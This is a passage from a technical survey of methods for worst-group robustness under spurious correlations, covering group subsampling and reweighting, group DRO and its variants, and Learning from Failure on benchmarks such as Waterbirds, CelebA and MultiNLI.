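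The reason is that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues multiplied the spurious feature by 4 and the noise features by 20. A small weight on the spurious feature therefore changes the output as much as a weight four times larger on the core feature, and the large noise features let the model memorise training examples with small weights. The model also learns large features sooner. SUBG led the model to the core feature, but RWG did so only with carefully timed early stopping.

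Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, offer an explanation that doesn't rely on noise features or memorisation. The maximum-margin boundary depends only on the outermost examples of each class, and a large group contains more extreme examples than a small one. If the data are Gaussian, a group of 56 examples will on average have about one that lies more than 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, while a group of 3,498 will have about one that lies more than 3.4 above it. The large group therefore extends further towards the boundary and pushes it away.

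A larger set of examples forms a cloud that extends further. This shifts the boundary towards the smaller class when the classes are unequal in size, and tilts it towards the spurious feature when the groups within each class are unequal. In the extreme case, the cloud of majority examples surrounds the minority examples of the same class, and training produces the same classifier as it would without them. Subsampling makes all the clouds extend equally far, which removes the tilt.

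Chaudhuri and colleagues find that discarding data brings no benefit for a uniform distribution, because its values have a fixed maximum that both large and small samples nearly reach. The benefit of subsampling depends on the extremes growing as the sample grows. In their abstract, they attribute it to "heavy tails", which is misleading. Their main example is the Gaussian, which they class as light-tailed, and they leave heavy-tailed distributions out of the analysis.

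The explanations differ most in the kind of spurious feature they require. Sagawa and colleagues' explanation requires the spurious feature to be less noisy than the core feature, and does not depend particularly on the shape of the tails. The theorem about surrounded examples requires the majority and minority groups of a class to lie close together. With Gaussian groups of 3,498 and 56 examples, the two centres could be at most about 1.3 standard deviations apart, so the background would have to be fairly hard to recognise. If the centres are further apart, the boundary can still tilt part of the way.

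Chaudhuri and colleagues tested their account on features from a network fine-tuned with ERM. Refitting the last layer on a group-balanced subsample raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about as large when they kept only the four main directions of variation in the features. However, they compared subsampling with ERM and not with reweighting, so the gains could come from ERM giving small groups little weight. Their check of the tails showed little more than that the features don't look uniform.

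The analysis also assumes that every group has the same shape. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, measured the spread of each group's features in fine-tuned networks. The minority group was at least as spread out along its main direction of variation as the majority group of the same class in all but one run for one class of CelebA.

All of these accounts rely at least partly on the maximum-margin limit, and real training may stop far from it. The best general bound on the distance from the limit shrinks like $\log\log t / \log t$ after $t$ steps, so going from ten thousand steps to a million reduces the bound by only about a fifth. Hill and colleagues retrained last layers for ten times the usual number of steps and found that they still had not converged to the maximum-margin classifier. A group's margin was also a poor predictor of its test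 accuracy, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and roughly zero on CivilComments. Their test covers only the last layer, but it suggests that the limit describes the direction in which training moves better than it describes the model people end up using.

More recently, Bombari and Mondelli study large models trained with ERM, without reweighting the examples. They prove that a random-features model behaves like a linear regression with a penalty on its coefficients, and that the strength of this penalty depends on the number of parameters. Their finding that a penalty can increase reliance on the spurious feature therefore applies to some overparameterised models, but it doesn't show how reweighting affects them.

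### Accuracy that falls during long training

Since the weights lose their effect gradually, reweighting can look successful early in training and fail later. On the benchmarks, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined with RWY and RWG, while SUBG stayed more stable. On Waterbirds, their best RWG models came from the third epoch of a possible 360 (an epoch is as many draws as there are training examples) and used the strongest weight penalty they tried. The best SUBG models came from around epoch 175, though an epoch of SUBG has only 224 images.

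They also limited the choice to models with a weak penalty and no early stopping. Averaged over four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for RWG, 6.5 for RWY and 8.5 for SUBY, but only 1.5 for SUBG. SUBY's drop shows that subsampling alone doesn't ensure stability. It must also remove the imbalance between groups, and SUBY leaves most of that imbalance in place.

RWG's sampler makes overfitting easy. On Waterbirds, it draws each waterbird on land about 21 times per epoch and each landbird on land about once every three epochs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that RWG with early stopping therefore resembles subsampling, because training ends before the model has seen much of the majority. They say the model has seen 44% of the majority images on CelebA after three epochs, but their formula gives 44% after one epoch and about 83% after three. The resemblance is weak, since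 SUBG keeps 2% of the non-blond images.

LaBonte and colleagues found a more severe decline with class balancing. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 on images and BERT on text until the loss was close to zero, which took about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA. With RWY, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments fell until it was no better than without balancing. Weighting the loss by class gave the same result.

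LaBonte and colleagues believe that the model overfits the minority group within the rare class, such as blond men, because those few examples recur so often in training. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. This would explain why Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, who used group-labelled validation data to decide when to stop, got good results from RWY on the same datasets. Using RWY with standard settings and no group-labelled validation data is closer to what LaBonte and colleagues studied.

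LaBonte and colleagues compared pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and found that larger ones generally had higher worst-group accuracy if the class balancing suited the dataset. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger networks did no better or did worse. Wider networks also did worse in the earlier CelebA result, but that result came from small networks trained with a group-reweighted loss, so it may not apply to large pretrained models.

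### Subsets that lose too much

SUBG can succeed with 224 bird photographs because the network has already learned about birds from ImageNet. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues take the result as a sign that the benchmark tasks may be too easy. The data that SUBG discards may be needed on tasks where pretraining helps less.

MultiNLI comes closer to that case. SUBG keeps 1,521 sentence pairs from each of six groups, or 4.4% of the training set. Its worst-group accuracy was 68.9%, barely above ERM's 67.6% and well below group DRO's 78.0%. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues argue that balancing discards too much data here, because only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation word and the classifier has much else to learn. But RWG discards nothing and still reached only 69.6%. The loss of data therefore can't be the whole explanation unless, as they suggest, stopping RWG after two epochs restricts the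 model in a similar way.

SUBY keeps far more data but can discard examples from a small group. On Waterbirds, it keeps only 30% of the landbirds, which reduces the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, the only small group, blond men, is in the rare class, so SUBY keeps all of them. It was their best method on that dataset. They conclude that SUBY is risky when the larger class contains a small minority group.

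That rule doesn't cover every failure. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues advise against SUBY altogether, partly because it scored 51.2% on CivilComments, compared with 61.3% for ERM. The larger class in that dataset is non-toxic comments, and its smaller group has 90,337 examples, so a shortage of examples from that group is unlikely to be the cause.

As a remedy, LaBonte and colleagues propose a mixture of SUBY and RWY. It discards examples from the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, such as 2 to 1, and then samples so that the classes are balanced on average in each mini-batch. A ratio of 1 to 1 gives SUBY, and the original ratio gives RWY. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2 to 1 keeps 2,226 landbirds, including about 111 on water, and all 1,113 waterbirds. The model trains on more examples from the larger class than with SUBY and repeats examples from the smaller class less often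 than with RWY.

The best ratio was 2 to 1 on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, and 3 to 1 on CivilComments, with 77.6%. On CelebA, nothing beat SUBY's 74.1%, though the mixture avoided most of RWY's collapse. The advantage on Waterbirds is uncertain because RWY scored 79.9% there, and the gap of about eight test images is well within sampling error.

The ratio can be chosen without group labels. LaBonte and colleagues selected the method by worst-class accuracy on the validation set, and on all three datasets they made the same choice as when they used worst-group accuracy.

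## Group DRO: minimising the loss of the worst group

Group balancing sets how much each group counts before training begins. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the group weights during training, shifting weight towards the groups that currently have the highest loss.

### From mixtures of groups to the worst group

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares a model for test data that may differ from the training data. The user specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, which contains every distribution the test data might follow. Training then looks for the parameters with the lowest loss under the worst of these distributions:

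$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Many DRO methods let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. If the distance is large, the worst of them may be one that would never occur, and the model gives up accuracy to guard against it. Sagawa and colleagues use their knowledge of the spurious attribute to choose a smaller set. They let the proportions of the groups change but keep the distribution within each group the same. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and there are $m$ groups, the set is

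$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

On Waterbirds, this includes both the training distribution, in which 1.2% of images show waterbirds on land, and a distribution that consists entirely of such images.

The expected loss under a mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, where $L_g(\theta)$ is the expected loss in group $g$. This is a weighted average of the group losses. It can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when that group has all the weight. The worst case over infinitely many mixtures is therefore just the highest group loss:

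$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell] = \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Suppose the loss is 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.9 for landbirds on water, 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. ERM minimises the average over the training set, which is 0.17, and waterbirds on land contribute only about 0.02 of that. Group DRO minimises the largest of the four group losses, which here is the 1.5 for waterbirds on land.

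Group DRO treats each group's distribution as known, which is a strong assumption when a group has only 56 training images. Two extensions relax this assumption. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) allows for uncertainty in the group distributions, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) trains on the worst small shift of each example's features.

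### The algorithm, line by line

Finding the worst group exactly before each update would take a pass over the whole training set. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and changes the weights gradually. Each step has four parts:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for every group, and draw a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
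2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell(\theta;(x,y))}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. A higher loss raises the weight more.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

In practice, each step uses the mean loss of each group in a mini-batch. If $\eta_q$ were zero, the weights would stay equal and the algorithm would reduce to reweighting by group (RWG).

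The next table applies parts 2 and 3 to the losses above. The weights start equal, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and each update covers all four groups.

| Group | Loss | Starting weight | After 1 update | After 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Landbird on water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

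If the losses stayed fixed, as the last column assumes, the ratio between the weights of groups $g$ and $h$ after $t$ updates would be $e^{\eta_q t (L_g - L_h)}$, so even a small difference in loss would eventually give one group nearly all the weight. After 100 updates, waterbirds on land would have 99.8% of it. In real training, the growing weight leads to larger gradient steps on waterbirds on land, so their loss falls and another group may become the worst. Ideally, training settles where the hardest groups have equal losses.

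Keeping one number per group adds little to the running time. Sagawa and colleagues reported a difference of less than 5% from ordinary training, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured 39 minutes per epoch for both ERM and group DRO.

The algorithm comes with a convergence guarantee if the loss is a convex function of the parameters. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the amount by which the worst-group loss exceeds its lowest possible value, for the average of the parameters over $T$ steps. Then

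$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le \frac{2\sqrt{10}\,m}{\sqrt{T}}\,\sqrt{(B_\Theta B_\nabla)^2 + B_\ell^2 \ln m}$$

Here $B_\Theta$ limits the length of the parameter vector, $B_\nabla$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, and $B_\ell$ limits the loss itself. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, the bound is about $39/\sqrt{T}$, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 takes around 150,000 steps.

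The loss of a ResNet-50 is not convex, so the guarantee does not apply to the benchmark experiments. *Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* proves the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate for its extension, but only if the network's features stay fixed. Newer work on optimisers does not assume convexity. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) covers group DRO, among other problems, but needs a different assumption about the shape of the objective.

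### Why group DRO needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO in three settings. In the first, they trained to convergence with standard regularisation, for 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. In the second, they raised the weight penalty $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. In the third, they returned to the standard penalty but stopped the image networks after one epoch and the text network after three. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

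| Benchmark and setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, to convergence | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, to convergence | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
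| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, to convergence | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA when trained to convergence. Group DRO made no difference because ERM also reduces every group's training loss to almost zero. A group's loss can't exceed the average loss divided by the group's share of the data. Blond men make up 1/117 of the CelebA training set, so if the average loss is 0.0001, theirs is at most about 0.012. When the average loss is close enough to zero, the largest group loss is therefore also close to zero. The group weights also stop changing, since each update multiplies them by almost exactly 1.

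With a strong penalty, the network can no longer fit every training image, so the choice of objective affects the result. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group training accuracy falls to 40.4%, while group DRO's stays at 93.4%. The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO keeps most of its advantage on test images, with a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% against ERM's 37.8%. Early stopping gives a similar result, with 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ERM. In both settings, group DRO's average test accuracy on CelebA is two to three percentage points lower than ERM's.

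Without the extra regularisation, group DRO scored 76.9% on worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds, against 60.0% for ERM. The gap is about 109 test images, or more than six standard errors. Group DRO gave no improvement on CelebA and little if any on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues say that it did not improve worst-group test accuracy without the extra regularisation, which is incorrect for Waterbirds.

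The strong-penalty runs also used a learning rate ten times lower on CelebA and 100 times lower on Waterbirds, because the penalty interacts with the network's normalisation layers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the slower training.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues provide separate evidence that regularisation matters. In their test without a strong penalty or early stopping, group DRO lost 10.3 points of worst-group accuracy, nearly as much as RWG did.

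The right kind and amount of regularisation depend on the dataset. For the text network on MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 10, and none improved worst-group accuracy. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found that a penalty of 1.0 made group DRO fail altogether on CelebA. They attribute this to instability in the alternating updates of the group weights and the network.

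With too little regularisation, worst-group validation accuracy in the Waterbirds runs began to swing widely after about 100 epochs. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, so the problem would not be visible from the training curves alone.

Applying group DRO to fewer parameters can also limit overfitting. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with ERM on 70% of the training data and used group DRO on the remaining 30%. When they fitted only the last layer with group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. When they retrained the whole network on the same 30%, it was 79.8% and 78.3%, even after a search over penalties.

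### An adjustment for group size

Regularisation reduces overfitting more in some groups than in others. In Sagawa and colleagues' strong-penalty run on Waterbirds, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points for waterbirds on land and by 1.0 point for landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land had the lowest test accuracy, 84.6%, so the network must have classified all 56 of their training images correctly. Group DRO sets group weights from training loss alone, so it tends to move weight away from the group that does worst on new images.

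To correct for this, they add a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

In this formula, $L_g$ is the training loss of group $g$, $n_g$ is its number of training examples, and $C$ is a constant to tune. The square root in the term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ comes from standard bounds on overfitting, which shrink at the same rate, $1/\sqrt{n_g}$. At $C = 2$, the term is 0.267 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.034 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The waterbirds therefore have the higher adjusted loss unless their training loss is at least 0.23 lower. The term does not depend on the network's parameters, so it affects training only through the group weights.

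On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. That is about 38 more test images classified correctly, or 3.2 standard errors, so the gain is probably real. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The best value was $C = 2$, and at $C = 4$ the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

On CelebA, the model classified only two more blond men correctly with the adjustment. The smallest group has 1,387 examples, so at $C = 2$ the adjustment terms for the smallest and largest groups differ by only 0.05. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the adjustment helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA or MultiNLI.

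Published scores for group DRO on Waterbirds vary widely because the method has so many settings to choose. Sagawa and colleagues report 91.4% after searching over penalties, adjustments and stopping times. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give 78.6%, which they took from an earlier benchmark study. Their method adds a penalty to group DRO that discourages the last layer from using feature differences between backgrounds. It scored 91.2%, 12.6 points above their baseline but slightly below the result from Sagawa and colleagues.

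### Group DRO compared with fixed weights

Group DRO adjusts the group weights throughout training. It might seem simpler to find good weights once and use them from the start, as RWG does by weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist if the loss is continuous and convex, and the parameter space and the uncertainty set are both closed, bounded and convex. Under these conditions, the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter, so there is a saddle point $(\theta^*, Q^*)$. Here $Q^*$ is the worst mixture for $\theta^*$, and $\theta^*$ has the lowest possible loss under $Q^*$, so the weights are the group proportions in $Q^*$.

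Their counterexample for non-convex losses has two training examples and one parameter between 0 and 1. The DRO solution $\theta^*$ has a worst-case loss of 0.6. But minimising the weighted loss leads to $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ for any choice of weights, and both have a worst-case loss of 1.0.

Suppose, for instance, that both examples have a loss of 0.6 at $\theta^*$, while their losses are 0 and 1 at $\theta_1$, and 1 and 0 at $\theta_2$. If the weights sum to one, the weighted loss at $\theta^*$ is always 0.6, but it is at most 0.5 at whichever of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ has zero loss on the more heavily weighted example. No choice of weights therefore makes $\theta^*$ the minimiser. If the loss were convex, the point halfway between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would have a loss of at most 0.5 on both examples, so $\theta^*$ could not be the DRO solution.

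Suitable weights may therefore not exist for a neural network, and where they do, finding them requires solving the DRO problem. Inverse group frequency is only a guess at these weights, and it can be a poor one. On MultiNLI, reweighting by group reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

On MultiNLI, an entailment pair with a negation word gets 44 times the weight of an entailment pair without one. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that this overemphasises the rare group and hurts performance on the others. Group DRO can avoid this because it lowers a group's weight once that group's loss falls below that of the others.

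Group DRO's lead on MultiNLI held up in the later comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, who tried 50 random configurations for every method.

Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues help explain group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI. They refitted the last layer of one ERM network in three ways and got 78.0% with group DRO, 67.0% with reweighting and 64.0% with subsampling. Fitting a last layer with the logistic loss is a convex problem, so some set of fixed weights should match group DRO here. The 11-point gap between group DRO and reweighting therefore suggests that inverse frequencies are the wrong weights for MultiNLI, and non-convexity isn't needed to explain it.

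The results on CivilComments are less clear. In the last-layer comparison, group DRO reached 69.1% worst-group accuracy, against 56.4% for reweighting. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained whole networks, reweighting did slightly better than group DRO, with 72.0% against 69.9%.

### Groups whose loss stays high

Group DRO assumes that more training on a group with high loss can reduce that loss. If a group has many wrong labels or is inherently difficult, its loss stays high and group DRO keeps increasing its weight.

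*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) tested group DRO on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20% of the training labels flipped in one of the larger groups. The model was too small to memorise the flipped labels. Group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group and neglected the small one. The paper's alternative, which weights each group by how training on it affects the others, avoided this. The parameters it learned also varied less over six runs, with a variance of 0.32 against 1.88 for group DRO.

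This can happen quickly. With two classes and 20% of the noisy group's labels flipped, no model that generalises can get the average logistic loss on that group below 0.50. If the other groups have a loss near zero and $\eta_q$ is 0.1, the noisy group's weight grows relative to theirs by a factor of about 150 every 100 updates.

Group DRO is risky when one group has much noisier labels than the others. An overparameterised network could remove the resulting difference in loss by memorising the flipped labels, but the regularisation that group DRO needs is meant to prevent memorisation.

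A more realistic case comes from speech recognition. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, fine-tuned two pretrained networks on sets of six languages, with each language as a group. The standard loss for this task tends to be higher for longer recordings. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight even though it was among the languages the model recognised best. In one run, the weights swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and a single language had almost all the weight for long periods.

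Group DRO had a higher error rate on the worst language than ordinary training in seven of 14 comparisons, and a higher average error rate in all 14. It did help in some cases, such as on one set where it lowered the character error rate for Japanese from 90.0% to 62.2%.

Bartelds and colleagues made two changes. They gave every batch roughly the same total duration of audio, and they divided each group's loss by its current weight plus a constant $\alpha$:

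$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta_q L_g/(q_g+\alpha)}}{\sum_{h} q_h \, e^{\eta_q L_h/(q_h+\alpha)}}$$

A group that already has a large weight now gains weight more slowly. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the four fixed Waterbirds losses used earlier, the weights would settle at 0, 0.35, 0.65 and 0. Under the original update, the third group would eventually have all the weight.

The modified method had the lowest worst-language error rate in all 14 comparisons. In the largest improvement over ordinary training, the rate fell from 97.2% to 51.4%. Both changes mattered. On the set with Japanese, one network's worst-language error rate was 57.5% with both, 84.6% without the duration matching and 102.1% without the smoothing. (The rate can exceed 100% because the model can insert extra characters.)

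Penalising uneven weights also slows the concentration. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) subtracts $\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, u)$ from the quantity that the weights maximise. The distribution $u$ gives every group the same weight, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$ is from $u$. This $\lambda$ is separate from the weight penalty on the network. For fixed losses, the best weights are proportional to $e^{L_g/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the Waterbirds example gives 0.04, 0.21, 0.70 and 0.05. These are the same weights as after 20 ordinary updates, but further updates no longer change them.

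Smoothing limits how much weight a hard group can take, but the group still gets extra weight for a loss that training can't reduce. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021) argues that plain DRO makes sense only when the groups are of comparable difficulty, and proposes calibrating the losses so that training controls how much worse a shared model does on each group than a model trained for that group alone. This requires an estimate of each group's difficulty, which means training extra models or finding a reliable substitute. Bartelds and colleagues decided against it for speech because the extra models would have needed much more computation and they knew of no reliable substitute.

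### Overlapping and badly specified groups

The algorithm assigns each example to a single group, but the 16 evaluation groups in CivilComments overlap. A separate group for every combination of the eight identities and two labels would give 512 groups, many probably with few examples.

Researchers have therefore trained with simpler groups. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the merged identity attribute. Nguyen and colleagues followed an earlier benchmark and defined the training groups by the label and whether the text mentions Black people, but evaluated on all 16 groups. Their group DRO model reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 63.2% for ERM. The gain suggests that using one identity to define the training groups can also help identities that the objective doesn't include.

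In an appendix, Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO with badly specified groups. On CelebA, they replaced the attribute "Male" with "Wearing Lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. These five yes-or-no attributes and the two hair colours make 64 groups.

They trained group DRO on these groups with a strong penalty and measured accuracy on the original four groups. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. If blond men were the worst group in each case, the model trained with the wrong groups misclassified 14 more of the 180 blond men in the test set than the model trained with the correct ones, a difference of about two standard errors.

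The experiment shows that group DRO can tolerate irrelevant attributes if another attribute closely follows the true spurious one, as lipstick follows sex in celebrity portraits. This is encouraging for anyone who has only a rough idea of the spurious attribute, but it is a single experiment on one dataset, and it provides no evidence about a weak stand-in or a missing attribute.

### Group DRO in language-model training

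Recent work on language models uses the same weight update with other kinds of groups. In pretraining, the groups are usually sources of text, such as web pages, books and code, and the aim is to choose the proportion of each. DoReMi, the best-known example, first trains a reference model on an initial mixture (*Data Mixing Agent*, 2025). DoReMi then trains a second model with group DRO and uses the resulting weights as the mixture for the final model.

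DoReMi bases its weights on excess loss, the loss beyond that of the reference model. As in the calibration proposal, a source that is hard for every model therefore doesn't gain weight for that reason alone. The weights can still oscillate so much that a stable mixture may require training on a large part of the corpus, according to *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026).

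*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tries a steadier update, with a KL penalty on the group weights, in continued pretraining of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The paper is mainly theoretical and presents this experiment as preliminary. It measures average accuracy across tasks, so the experiment does not test whether the update helps the data source on which the model does worst.

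Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply group DRO to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They group the problems by how often the model has recently solved them, so a problem changes group as the model improves. Groups with a higher average loss get larger updates.

They trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The share of benchmark problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. These figures may be too high because they come from the best checkpoint of each run, and they too are averages.

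A smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark did measure performance on the worst group. Ordinary reinforcement learning solved 33.9% of that group's problems on the first attempt, and a version of group DRO with class-based groups solved 37.7%, though its weight became concentrated on about 12 groups. Panaganti and colleagues then smoothed the losses over time and corrected for how often each group appeared, which kept about 24 groups active and raised the worst group's score to 39.6%.

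## Learning from Failure: training against a deliberately biased model

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but Learning from Failure (LfF) looks for the minority examples without using group labels. It trains a biased network to rely on the spurious attribute as heavily as possible. At the same time, it trains a second network with extra weight on the examples the biased network gets wrong. Only the second network is used afterwards.

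### Easy and hard spurious attributes

The method is based on two observations that Nam and colleagues made with coloured digits. A correlation does harm only if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the label. When it is easier, the network fits the examples that follow the correlation before it fits the counterexamples. Much of the literature calls the first kind of example bias-aligned and the second bias-conflicting.

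They also swapped the label and the spurious attribute on Corrupted CIFAR-10, with the same result. The dataset consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, each kind nearly always paired with its own corruption, such as fog or pixelation. A network trained to name the object scored 22.7% on an evaluation set without the correlation, against 80.0% for a network whose training data also lacked it. Networks trained to name the corruption scored 98.3% and 99.6%, respectively. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022) repeated the swap on X-rays whose source correlated with the diagnosis, and a network trained to detect pneumonia quickly learned the source.

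A stricter test would make the spurious attribute easier or harder to learn without affecting the label. Nam and colleagues came close to this. When they made the corruptions more severe, ERM's accuracy fell from 35.4% to 22.7%, but a severe corruption also hides the object. Varying the random noise in the digits' colours is a cleaner test because it doesn't change their shapes. In that test, ERM's accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 51.0%. The colours were probably easy to tell apart at every noise level, so this result neither supports the idea nor counts against it.

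### The two losses

Both networks start together and see the same mini-batches. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy (GCE) loss:

$$\mathrm{GCE} = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's label, and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, the formula turns into the standard cross-entropy loss, $\mathrm{CE} = -\ln p_y$. The gradients of the two losses differ by a single factor:

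$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{GCE}}{\partial \theta} = p_y^{\,q}\, \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{CE}}{\partial \theta}$$

The factor is close to 1 for examples the network already gets right and close to 0 for those it gets badly wrong. Suppose 99 of 100 examples follow the correlation and have $p_y = 0.99$, while the one counterexample has $p_y = 0.01$. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the score of an example's own label has magnitude $1 - p_y$. These magnitudes add up to 0.99 for the 99 examples, the same as for the counterexample alone. With $q = 0.7$, the factor is 0.993 for each of the 99 examples and 0.040 for the counterexample, so the 99 examples' total is about 25 times as large.

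Nothing in the loss refers to the spurious attribute, though. At the start of training all the probabilities are similar, so the factor weights all examples about equally. The bias arises because the model learns the easy attribute first, which raises the probabilities of the examples that follow it, and GCE then widens the gap between these examples and the rest. If the core feature were just as easy to learn, GCE would strengthen the model's reliance on it too.

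The second network minimises cross-entropy with a weight on each example, computed from the cross-entropy losses of the biased network (B) and the second network (D):

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D}$$

For an example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80, the losses are 0.051 and 0.223, and the weight is 0.051/0.274, or 0.19. The table gives other cases.

| Example | $p_y$, biased network | $p_y$, second network | Weight |
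|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the correlation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Follows it, and the biased network is surer | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| Counterexample | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Counterexample, after the second network has learned it | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Counterexample that both networks have memorised | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

If counterexamples make up 1% of the data, weights of 0.71 for them and 0.19 for the other examples give them only 3.7% of the total weight. Their share rises to 62% if the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on the other examples. The method therefore needs a biased network that is extremely confident on the examples that follow the correlation.

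The weighted loss of an example is $\mathrm{CE}_B\,\mathrm{CE}_D/(\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D)$, which is always smaller than $\mathrm{CE}_B$. So once the biased network fits an example almost perfectly, that example adds almost nothing to the second network's weighted loss, even if the second network gets it wrong. In group DRO, by contrast, a high loss raises the weight.

Nam and colleagues computed the weights from a moving average of each loss, with a decay of 0.7, because this made training more stable. The published algorithm omits this step, which is described in an appendix. They also fixed $q$ at 0.7 throughout, following the paper that introduced GCE.

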